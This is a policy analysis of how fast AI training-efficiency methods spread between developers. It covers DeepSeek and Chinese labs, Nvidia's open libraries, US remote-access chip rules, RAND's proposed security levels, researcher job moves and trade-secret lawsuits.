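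Chinese developers have since come to borrow each other's designs routinely. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* identifies three borrowed designs in the model, which Zhipu released in August 2026: DeepSeek's sparse attention, DeepSeek's new connections between layers, and Kimi Delta Attention, a substitute for full attention that needs less compute and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published ten months earlier. Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The same notes describe one component of K3, the previous version, as essentially the same as one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

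Most of these methods reduce computation on long texts, and they save more when a model runs than when it trains. The Zhipu team says sparse attention cuts the attention calculation for long sequences by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so the saving over a whole training run must be smaller. These cases are better evidence of how quickly methods spread than of how valuable a secret method is.

Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that new architecture, training methods and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025). Nobody outside the company has checked this figure. By the delay formula, hiding all of these improvements forever would delay an excluded actor by at most about 8 months. Moonshot published a technical report and the model's parameters in the same month it announced K3.

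### DeepSeek under chip controls

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that used better methods to make up for a lack of chips. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first US export controls of October 2022. Those controls barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China but allowed the H800, which had slower links between chips. The United States barred the H800 too in October 2023. DeepSeek announced V3, which it had trained on H800s, in December 2024.

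The company's own designs include the compressed form of attention, the sparse layers with many small experts, the rule that uses biases to balance them, and sparse attention. It also took much from published work. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the 2026 model uses Muon, which an independent researcher published in 2024, and a training task in which the model predicts several tokens at once, which came largely from researchers at Meta. A fixed rule from 2021 assigns tokens to experts in the model's first few sparse layers.

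One component combines a published idea with DeepSeek's own fix for it. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole network. Other researchers had proposed Hyper-Connections, which replace this single vector with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated mixing can amplify the signal. Left unfixed, this problem would have made the idea of little use in a large model. DeepSeek therefore restricted the matrix of mixing weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1 in every row and column, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. The change makes a main stage of training take 6.7 per cent longer.

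DeepSeek adopted the Muon optimiser more than a year after its publication. By then Moonshot had used a modified version to train a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. DeepSeek followed Moonshot's published advice on scaling Muon's updates, which let DeepSeek keep the settings from its old optimiser.

DeepSeek's famous training cost covers only a small part of its work. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, or $5.576 million in total. DeepSeek stated in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000. DeepSeek used the $2 hourly rate in place of the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek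 and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, those chips could have completed all of V3's stated training in little more than two days. The estimate is uncertain, but a large difference between the final run and the total is normal, since laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. An actor that obtained a finished recipe would therefore save much of the cost of searching for it, and the efficiency multiplier does not include that saving.

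DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a rare estimate of the advantage that leading developers got from unshared methods. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the best Chinese developers probably needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their architecture and training were weaker, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again, to four times as much. Keeping methods with that combined effect secret permanently could delay an excluded actor by almost a year. However, Liang could not see his rivals' methods, so he inferred the gap from their results. He also said that his company's main problem was bans on chips, not money.

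DeepSeek did later get more chips. By the training-compute formula, training the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 and just below the EU's threshold. That figure excludes attention over long texts and later training. DeepSeek judges that the model's reasoning is about 3 to 6 months behind that of the best closed models. The model also trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge, where scores tend to depend on model size. In December 2025, DeepSeek blamed the narrower knowledge of its previous model, V3.2, on having less training compute.

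Outside analysts also see a gap between American and Chinese AI that efficiency has not closed. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese models lagged by several months or more, and that export controls had slowed Chinese developers in the near term. He said the models were as close as they were because of a mix of efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing abroad and training on American models' outputs. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying the gap may be widening. When K3 launched, Kimi (2026) acknowledged that it trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

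DeepSeek's history shows that a skilled team with thousands of chips can stay within months of the leaders while the leaders keep their methods secret. It does not show how much closer DeepSeek would have come if the leaders had published everything. Chan also lists several routes other than rediscovery, so we cannot credit the short lag to rediscovery alone.

### Knowing that a method works

A product can help rivals find the method behind it sooner, even if its maker keeps that method secret. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. Trying them in random order takes 11 months on average. If a rival's product rules out all but two, the average falls to three months.

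OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave this kind of help by naming reinforcement learning and showing that the gain kept growing with compute. DeepMind's contest result and brief outline did the same for protein structure prediction. Either developer would have had to hide the result too to keep its method exclusive for longer, by delaying the product or restricting it to a few customers. Developers are unlikely to do that for security alone, because they would lose revenue and prestige.

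Many efficiency methods give no such signal. If a developer finds a filter for web text that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, outsiders see only a somewhat better or cheaper model, which could have many causes, so they don't know there is anything to copy. Such secrets could last much longer than o1's, although each is worth less.

The published methods in the table can be roughly compared with the hidden ones. Another developer had a working version of DeepSeek's sparse attention about five months after its publication, and of Kimi Delta Attention after ten. For reasoning training, this took two to four months from the first public sign of the method, even though OpenAI had not described it. Hidden methods therefore did not spread more slowly than published ones once outsiders knew that they worked. The comparison is partly unfair because rivals had far more reason to hurry after o1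 than after a more efficient form of attention. But a follower has to schedule, train and test a new model whether or not the method is published, so if OpenAI had published its method in September 2024, DeepSeek's preview might have appeared only a few weeks earlier. Most of the delay from secrecy would then have come in the months before the announcement, when few outsiders knew there was anything to look for.

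### Secrets that are missing from the table

The table includes a method only after someone outside has learned of it, so it omits the methods that are still secret, which are the ones with the longest exclusive periods. If developers made ten discoveries in the same month, and five spread after six months while the other five stayed secret for five years, a table drawn up after two years would contain only the first five. It would show an average exclusive period of six months, when the true average is two years and nine months.

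Statisticians correct for this in medical trials by counting the patients who are still alive when the trial ends. Nobody outside the laboratories can make a similar correction here, because they can't count the methods that are still secret. The recent cases are also a poor sample of developers, because all three come from Chinese companies that publish their methods. Chan observes that American companies now share less of their latest research. The table has no method that a closed American laboratory first used in 2025 or 2026, although those laboratories presumably found some.

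Other errors make a method look exclusive for longer than it was. A rival may rediscover it and tell nobody, as Anthropic may have done with reasoning training. The first public version can also appear months after the first working one.

For these reasons, the intervals are best read as examples of how quickly a method can spread, not as estimates of how long methods typically stay exclusive. They are compatible with a typical period of either four months or a year. If every new method stayed exclusive for four months, the steady stream of secrets described earlier would delay excluded actors by about three months. If the typical period were a year, the delay would be about nine months.

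### Who managed to copy

Most of the copying in the table required resources that only some excluded actors have. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the training-compute formula. The national laboratory could train either R1 or GLM-5 in a month, and its staff would presumably have skills similar to those of the models' developers, so these cases are good evidence about what it could do.

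A more modest case is the Korean model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which had 15 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. This took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the largest run of the smaller firm or state. Its developers trained twelve specialist models, then merged them into one by training a single model on its own answers, which the specialists graded. Xiaomi had introduced this approach half a year earlier in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The Korean team had national backing, however, and worked from a published method. The case is therefore evidence that such an actor can use a method after publication, but not that it could find a hidden one.

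There is little evidence about the small group. RoseTTAFold needed little compute, but the laboratory behind it had worked on protein structure for decades. With sparse attention, the obstacle is memory. The main stage of GLM-5's conversion took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula, half the small group's compute budget. But it started from a finished model with 744 billion parameters. Training that model at 16 bytes per parameter needs nearly 12 terabytes of memory, and the group's eight chips hold 0.64 terabytes.

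Small teams have reproduced reasoning training cheaply, but only in a narrow form and after DeepSeek had explained it. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used DeepSeek's description and a downloadable base model to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of chip time. A small group with neither would have had to wait much longer, until a better-equipped follower published the method. For such a group, the relevant exclusive period ends when the first holder or any successful copier makes the method public.

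## Chip vendors, cloud providers and open frameworks as spreaders of efficiency methods

The developers in the case histories were rivals, so each had to weigh the benefits of publishing a method against the advantage it would give up. Companies that sell chips or rent them out have less reason to keep methods secret. Nvidia earns more when more customers can train models efficiently on its chips, so it writes training software and gives it away. Its engineers also turn methods from other people's papers into working code, which can save an actor with little compute months of difficult engineering.

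### What the shared software contains

Nvidia has two main training libraries. Transformer Engine provides the parts of a model, such as attention and feed-forward layers, and fast kernels (small programs that run directly on the chip) for them. Megatron Core splits a model's training across many chips. It builds on PyTorch, an open framework that began at Meta and that most AI researchers use.

Many of the methods in these libraries came from outside Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Megatron Core supports the Muon optimiser, prediction of several tokens at once, and DeepSeek's way of choosing experts in groups. Nvidia's *Transformer Engine v2.15 Release Notes* list support for FlashAttention 4, the latest version of a method that academic researchers introduced in 2022.

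Shared code can give a small actor methods that it would have struggled to develop. One example is ZeRO, which Microsoft distributes in its open library DeepSpeed. PyTorch now includes its own version. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about 160 gigabytes of memory, too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. ZeRO divides this data among the chips, so eight H100s hold 20 gigabytes each. According to Barnett's catalogue, the original tests of ZeRO ran on hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second, about as much as 50 H100s. A group with only eight H100s could not repeat those tests, but it can use the method for free.

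Chipmakers also agree on number formats, which makes training recipes easier to move between chips. In 2023 AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm published a family of formats, including MXFP4, through the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs. AMD's MI355X and Huawei's Ascend 950DT both support MXFP4. Both companies have also built on Nvidia's open code. AMD maintains a version of Transformer Engine for its own chips, and Huawei's MindSpeed library adapts Megatron to Ascend chips. They had to write new kernels, but they could copy the overall design. Nvidia's openness therefore helps Huawei, the main alternative supplier for Chinese developers.

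### 8-bit training

IBM researchers reported in 2018 that they could train neural networks with most of the arithmetic in 8-bit floating point. The AI chips then on sale had no circuits for this arithmetic, so anyone using the method had to simulate it, which slowed training. Nvidia's H100, announced in March 2022, has such circuits, according to the company's *H100 Transformer Engine Supercharges AI Training*. Nvidia, Arm and Intel published a joint definition of two 8-bit formats that September, and Nvidia's Transformer Engine library was available by the end of the year. Most of the four years between the IBM paper and the library were spent waiting for a suitable chip.

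Nvidia's Transformer Engine library removed much of the specialist work of using 8-bit arithmetic. The user replaces a model's ordinary layers with Nvidia's and switches on 8-bit arithmetic for the chosen part of the program. According to Nvidia's *Transformer Engine documentation*, the layers track their own scaling factors. The user still has to notice when a run is going wrong and decide which layers need higher precision.

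Not everyone who had access to a library used it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16 bits in 2024, although its H100s supported 8-bit training. DeepSeek trained V3 in 8 bits that year, but with its own block-scaling software. In February 2025 it published DeepGEMM, a matrix-multiplication library for this kind of arithmetic. By March 2026 Nvidia's software also offered 8-bit block scaling, along with several other recipes, though users still have to switch low precision on.

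According to Nvidia, 8-bit arithmetic speeds up the overall training of large sparse models by 10 to 25 per cent. By the delay formula, keeping the method secret forever would have delayed an actor with few chips by at most one to two months.

### Expert-parallel training

Expert parallelism puts a sparse model's experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it. Google introduced the method in its GShard paper of June 2020, using its own chips and compiler. Microsoft's open libraries Tutel and DeepSpeed-MoE made it available to users of Nvidia chips by early 2022.

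These early systems had trouble with uneven demand for experts. If 100 tokens were assigned to an expert with room for 80, the software either skipped that expert for the other 20 or reserved extra space that was often empty. Gale and colleagues solved this in *MegaBlocks* (2022) by rearranging the calculation so that each expert could take any number of tokens. They reported that training was up to 40 per cent faster than with Tutel, and released the code.

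Communication was harder to fix. Nvidia's Megatron Core report gives the approximate amount that each chip sends at every sparse layer:

numbers sent = T × K × h × (P − 1) / P

T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the length of each token's vector and P the number of chips that share the experts. With 4,096 tokens, 8 experts, vectors of 7,168 numbers (the length in DeepSeek-V3) and 64 chips, each chip sends about 230 million numbers. Sending them in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic from 460 megabytes to 230. The experts' results then have to be sent back. Nvidia found that, without special measures, this communication can take up to 60 per cent of training time for a model like V3.

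DeepSeek described its remedies in December 2024 and released much of the code two months later. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) announced five releases in the week of 24 February, all of code that the company already used in its own online service, and presented them as a contribution to shared progress. The second day's release was DeepEP, which moves tokens between chips and can send them in 8 bits. The repository for DeepSeek's *DeepEP* (2025) lists a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the code. DeepSeek also released DualPipe, its schedule for communicating and computing at the same time.

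Nvidia has since built DeepEP into Megatron Core and written a simpler schedule that has much the same effect as DualPipe. On H100s, DeepEP alone left communication at 30 to 40 per cent of each training step for a V3-style model. Adding the schedule cut that share to under 5 per cent. If everything else took the same time, this would make training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because DeepEP occupies 20 of the chip's 132 processing units, which makes matrix multiplication about 20 per cent less efficient.

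Indefinitely hiding a 1.4- to 1.6-fold efficiency improvement would delay an actor by at most three to four months. Cutting the share of training time spent on communication between chips from 60 per cent to 5 would make training about 2.4 times as fast, so hiding how to do that would delay an actor by at most seven months. DeepSeek's releases removed most of that possible delay for anyone with suitable chips and engineers.

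| Stage | 8-bit training | Expert-parallel training |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 2018, IBM | June 2020, Google |
| First open library from a supplier | By the end of 2022, Nvidia's Transformer Engine | By January 2022, Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MoE |
| DeepSeek's code | February 2025, DeepGEMM | February 2025, DeepEP and DualPipe |
| In Nvidia's software by March 2026 | Several 8-bit recipes, including block scaling | DeepEP, and overlapping of communication with computation |
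| On by default? | No, the user chooses a recipe | No, the user sets the number of chips that share the experts |
| Skill the user still needs | Recognising unstable training and protecting sensitive layers | Dividing the model among chips and finding what slows it down |

### Recipes and rented chips

Cloud providers go further than chip vendors by offering complete training programs. Google maintains MaxText, an open program for training language models. Nvidia's instructions for using its 4-bit recipe in MaxText involve changing one setting and running an example script, which trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Blackwell chips. The recipe has a faster version and a slower one that first spreads out extreme values. Nvidia recommends the slower version if training does not converge well enough, so the user must be able to judge convergence. Amazon has offered ready-made recipes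 for training and adapting public models since December 2024. Microsoft distributes DeepSpeed to everyone, including customers of rival clouds.

Renting gives a customer the hardware these recipes need, already connected and maintained, including chips the customer may be unable to buy. Nvidia reports that Megatron Core trains a V3-style model at 1,048 trillion operations per second on each chip of its GB200 system, about three times the speed DeepSeek averaged on its H800s. At that rate, V3's main run would take about 875,000 chip-hours instead of 2.66 million. Most of the difference comes from the chips, since the GB200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.5 times the H800's. A Chinese developer that has Nvidia's code but not its newest chips therefore misses most of the speedup, unless it can rent those chips.

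Many Chinese companies rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power to Chinese companies from sites including some in Malaysia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). US authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they added it and six other South-East Asian companies to a trade blacklist on 23 November.

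### Where shared code falls short

Large runs still need skilled engineers. Under Nvidia's guide to Megatron Core, the user finds a way to fit the model into memory, chooses how to divide the work among the chips, then measures each part of a training step and removes the bottlenecks. These choices affect one another. For example, larger batches use the chips better but need more memory and more communication. Recording a sequence of kernels and replaying it reduces delays, but usually works only when every expert in the model receives a fixed number of tokens. Nvidia publishes its settings for V3 on two kinds of chip, but a team with a different model or network has to redo much of the tuning.

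Public code can also lag behind what a chip can do. H100s went on sale in late 2022, but FlashAttention-3, the first version designed for them, did not appear until July 2024. The FlashAttention-3 paper reported that the previous version used only 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed, while the new one reached 75 per cent. For more than a year and a half, a developer with good private kernels could have run attention up to twice as fast as the public version. The gain over a whole training run would have been much smaller, because attention is only part of the work.

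Some kernels remain private. Vendors work with their largest customers under confidentiality agreements, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that work never reaches the public libraries. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it was writing low-level kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for them. The contributions to Neuron may help other Trainium customers, but Anthropic did not promise to publish the kernels. Companies that design their own chips, such as Google, can keep even more in-house.

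Nvidia also writes much of its newest code for its newest chips. Its Transformer Engine library supports the 8-bit format MXFP8, like NVFP4, only on Blackwell chips. In March 2026, the faster of Megatron Core's two ways of running many experts together supported only 16-bit arithmetic, and only on Hopper. Nvidia was developing a replacement that would support low-precision formats on Blackwell. The national laboratory can use the older features on H200s, which are Hopper chips, and DeepSeek's releases fill some of the gaps because DeepSeek wrote them for Hopper.

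These shortcomings matter most to the smaller firm or state, which has enough chips to need Megatron Core but perhaps too few engineers to tune it well. The national laboratory could write much of the software itself, as DeepSeek did. The small group has only one machine, so it avoids most of the communication problems.

### Limits on remote access

Recent US rules and bills restrict who may use advanced chips remotely but place almost no limits on open training libraries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights, but the next administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

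Until that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat renting out computing power as an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it. A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

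The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China also covers remote rental of the chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the bureau a list of any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places, and check the restrictions on their access.

The bureau then issued its November rule on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the limit of about 750 H100s, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading one job over several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

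The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and had supported the House bill, apparently assuming it needed new powers. According to National Law Review, the bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies, but a court could disagree.

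Congress may settle part of this through the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and, according to Eastland, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Nvidia has said it will require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track where its chips are.

Better training software weakens the November limit because TPP measures a chip's peak speed. If a customer renting 750 H100s raises their actual speed from 30 to 45 per cent of the peak, it gets 50 per cent more operations and stays under the limit. The rule covers software and technology associated with the restricted chips, but US export law generally exempts published code, so a Chinese developer can still download Megatron Core, DeepEP and Nvidia's 4-bit recipe.

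### Which methods a developer can keep from its suppliers

Methods close to the hardware, such as number formats, kernels and ways of sending data between chips, are the hardest to keep from a chip vendor, because developers often need its help to get the full benefit. In its report on V3, DeepSeek asked chipmakers to design chips that keep more precise running sums and support block scaling in hardware. A vendor that adds such a feature will usually want to sell it to everyone. Nvidia also trains its own large models, so it can run into the same problems and publish its solutions even if no customer tells it about them.

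Model designs and training recipes are easier to hide. If a design uses only common operations, the developer can build it from public parts without telling anyone. An unusual design may need new kernels, but a developer with enough skilled engineers can write them privately. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 2.9 of Transformer Engine describe support for customers' own low-precision training recipes, so a developer can use Nvidia's open software without publishing its own settings.

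Suppliers don't need to know about data filters, text mixtures, learning-rate rules or the problems used in reinforcement learning, because a matrix multiplication works the same way whatever text the numbers came from. Some of these secrets may also bring larger gains than the methods suppliers spread. DatologyAI's dataset gave a gain of about 2.7 times over a good public one, while Nvidia reports a gain of 1.1 to 1.25 times for 8-bit training.

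Even so, a supplier can publish its own substitute. The team that trained *Dory1.0-4B* used Nvidia's libraries and 4-bit recipe. It also used the training data from Nemotron 3 Ultra, in Nvidia's two-stage order of varied text first and higher-quality text later. The team still had to decide where and for how long to use 4-bit arithmetic. It used 4-bit arithmetic even in the first and last main layers, and planned to switch to 16 bits after about 4.5 trillion of 6 trillion tokens. A run of that size takes on the order of 10^23 FLOP, which the smaller firm or state could afford but the small group could not.

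## Expert judgement, staff movement and court records: can the methods be kept secret?

A developer can hide a data filter or a learning-rate rule from its suppliers, but not from the employees who use it. Those employees may mention it to a friend or take it to their next job, and a thief may steal it from their computers. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. The evidence comes from security specialists, company insiders, press reports and court cases, and it is more useful for learning how methods can leak than how fast they do.

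### What makes a method hard to guard

The most detailed study is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it more efficient. The definition includes ways of preparing training data but excludes raw data, trained parameters and general knowledge that is already public. The study's examples include mixture-of-experts designs, low-precision training and data filtering.

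A short method is easier to steal because one person can memorise it. A method that many employees need for their work is more exposed than one that a small team keeps to itself. Exposure also depends on where the method is kept (in code, documents, slides or only in people's heads) and whether outsiders can infer it from the product.

A valuable method can be simple enough to describe briefly. For example, an overheard phone call could give away the central idea of the Transformer. Efficiency methods are also hard to keep secret because they save compute only if engineers use them in the main training run, so the developer usually has to tell people other than the inventors.

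### How methods get out

The RAND team lists 44 routes, in nine categories, by which an outsider could obtain a method. The categories include software intrusion, stolen credentials, surveillance, physical access, compromised suppliers and human sources. The team took 38 routes from an earlier RAND study on protecting model parameters. The other six matter more for methods than for parameters, mainly because people can pass on a method in conversation or show it on a screen.

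The team's judgements are based largely on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts individually. They considered human sources the biggest threat, including employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. They also thought several attack routes were open even to one person with a few days and $1,000, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

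The panel's scores don't measure how many attacks succeed in a year, so they can't be used to estimate how long a developer could keep a method to itself. Most of the panel's members specialised in security, and only one was an expert in AI research. Each expert judged whether a given class of attacker could use a given route, and the team converted the combined answers to a score from 1 to 5. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible.

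The team also does not estimate how much harm the theft of any particular method would do, but it warns that theft could save an adversary years of progress. By the delay formula, saving two years would require stolen methods with a combined multiplier of about 18, far more than any single method described so far is likely to provide. A thief also needs compute, data and engineers to use a training recipe, although a thief without them could sell the recipe to someone better equipped.

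### What strong protection would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five cumulative levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. They assume that the developer already protects its model parameters.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers and networks |
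| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with code names, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, limits on travel and remote work |
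| 5 | A thousand specialists with state support, several years and up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work on protected methods, separate facilities and suppliers for different compartments |

The team describes the burden of levels 4 and 5 in terms of working restrictions, not dollars. At level 4, staff would have to report relationships, submit social media posts for review and pass checks when they leave secure areas. They could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Level 5 might require living quarters on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The buildings could take years to construct and approve, and developers would probably need government help.

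Compartments also make research harder. Suppose a data researcher wants to know how a colleague's training recipe responds to different kinds of text. At level 3, she gets a written summary with the techniques removed. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark so investigators can trace a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer reviews the summary before someone hands it over on a physical device.

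Such restrictions could slow the developer's own progress, because methods often interact. Zhipu, for example, had to adapt the Muon optimiser to DeepSeek's compressed attention. A team allowed to see only one of the two methods would have found this harder. The RAND panel broadly agreed that the upper levels offer strong protection but cause serious disruption, and disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

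The security level a developer needs depends on whom it wants to delay. Levels 1 and 2 might stop the small group from stealing a method worth a factor of 3, but on the earlier assumptions, even with the method, the group could not reach the dangerous capability for 5.7 years. The national laboratory could reach it with the method in 10 months. The laboratory also has a state behind it, so it may be able to mount operations that only levels 4 and 5, the most expensive, are meant to stop.

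### What insiders know

In a May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Buck and Anders estimate the advantage of working inside a leading AI company. They ask how far into the future a well-connected outsider would have to see to know as much as an employee knows today. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view among the company staff he asked.

This estimate covers everything that would help someone make AI safer, including how companies train their models to behave and how they respond to problems, so it doesn't measure how long training methods stay secret. The essay ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important part. Buck also hears more than most outsiders because he often talks to company researchers, some of whom occasionally tell him things that seem to be important commercial secrets. A laboratory in a country without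 such contacts would presumably learn less. If new methods typically stayed exclusive for 2.5 months, a steady stream of secrets would delay excluded actors by at most about two months.

The essay also tells two second-hand stories. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling law before DeepMind published it, so at least three companies had the rule while the public did not. OpenAI was initially secretive about training models to reason, but Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew. If that is true, a developer may not know which methods only it has, and so may guard the wrong ones.

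Buck and Anders expect the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release new models quickly. It could then grow if one company gets well ahead, perhaps by using its own AI to speed up research, and no longer needs to release its best models.

### Publication delays and job changes

Some developers now delay publication on purpose. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. If every new method stayed exclusive for exactly six months, the earlier estimate implies that excluded actors would be delayed by at most 4.6 months. Methods may stay exclusive for less time, because someone can leak or rediscover them during the embargo, or for much longer, because some papers may never be published.

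A developer can keep its training methods secret and still disclose its models' dangers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) argues that safety test results and a company's reasons for considering its precautions sufficient overlap very little with its trade secrets. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

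She also told the senators that algorithmic secrets often fit in a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads to new employers, sometimes in other countries. California, where several leading developers are based, voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move directly from one laboratory to a rival. The old employer can enforce a confidentiality agreement or sue over stolen secrets, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed. British law is less strict about non-compete agreements, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year.

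Senior researchers move between competing AI companies. In 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and a senior Google DeepMind researcher went to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lead its basic AI research. Such moves are legal and do not imply that anyone disclosed a secret. They would help the new employer even if everyone kept their agreements, because researchers bring their experience and judgement with them.

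The number of people who know a method can matter more than how discreet each of them is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of them leave each year and one in five of those who leave passes the method on. Each person then has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it each year. If 50 people know the method, there is an even chance that it leaks within about eight months. If only five know it, it takes almost seven years to reach an even chance. For the national laboratory and a method worth a factor of 3, the first case means no delay and the second means the maximum delay of about 9 months.

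Many job changes are between American companies, which have their own reasons to keep a method secret. A leak between them does not immediately help an excluded actor, but it increases the number of people who could leak the method again.

Companies could screen and monitor their staff more closely. Toner warns that state employment law may discourage this, and asks Congress to consider clarifying what companies may do. She also opposes broad measures against foreign researchers, who contribute a great deal to American AI. She says in her testimony that Chinese AI researchers are innovative in their own right, which is a further reason not to expect too much from better security.

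### What trade-secret law can do

In the United States, information is a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win a claim for theft, the owner must also prove that someone acquired it by improper means. Reverse engineering a product or piecing together public information is legal, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026). A company that worked out the Chinchilla rule from the published size and token count of a rival's model would therefore not break trade-secret law.

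Owners can also lose protection by being careless. In January 2026 a California judge sided with OpenAI against a woman who had typed her alleged secret into ChatGPT, because she had disclosed it to others who had no duty to protect it.

The most prominent recent suit between AI developers failed. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through eight former xAI employees, who had allegedly taken source code and other confidential information to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI's amended complaint focused on an engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation he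 gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on 15 June and did not allow xAI to file again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

The case did not establish whether the employees had taken anything, but it shows how hard it is to hold a new employer responsible. The former employer has to connect the new one to the theft, and usually cannot see what its former staff do there. xAI had separately sued one former employee a month before it sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

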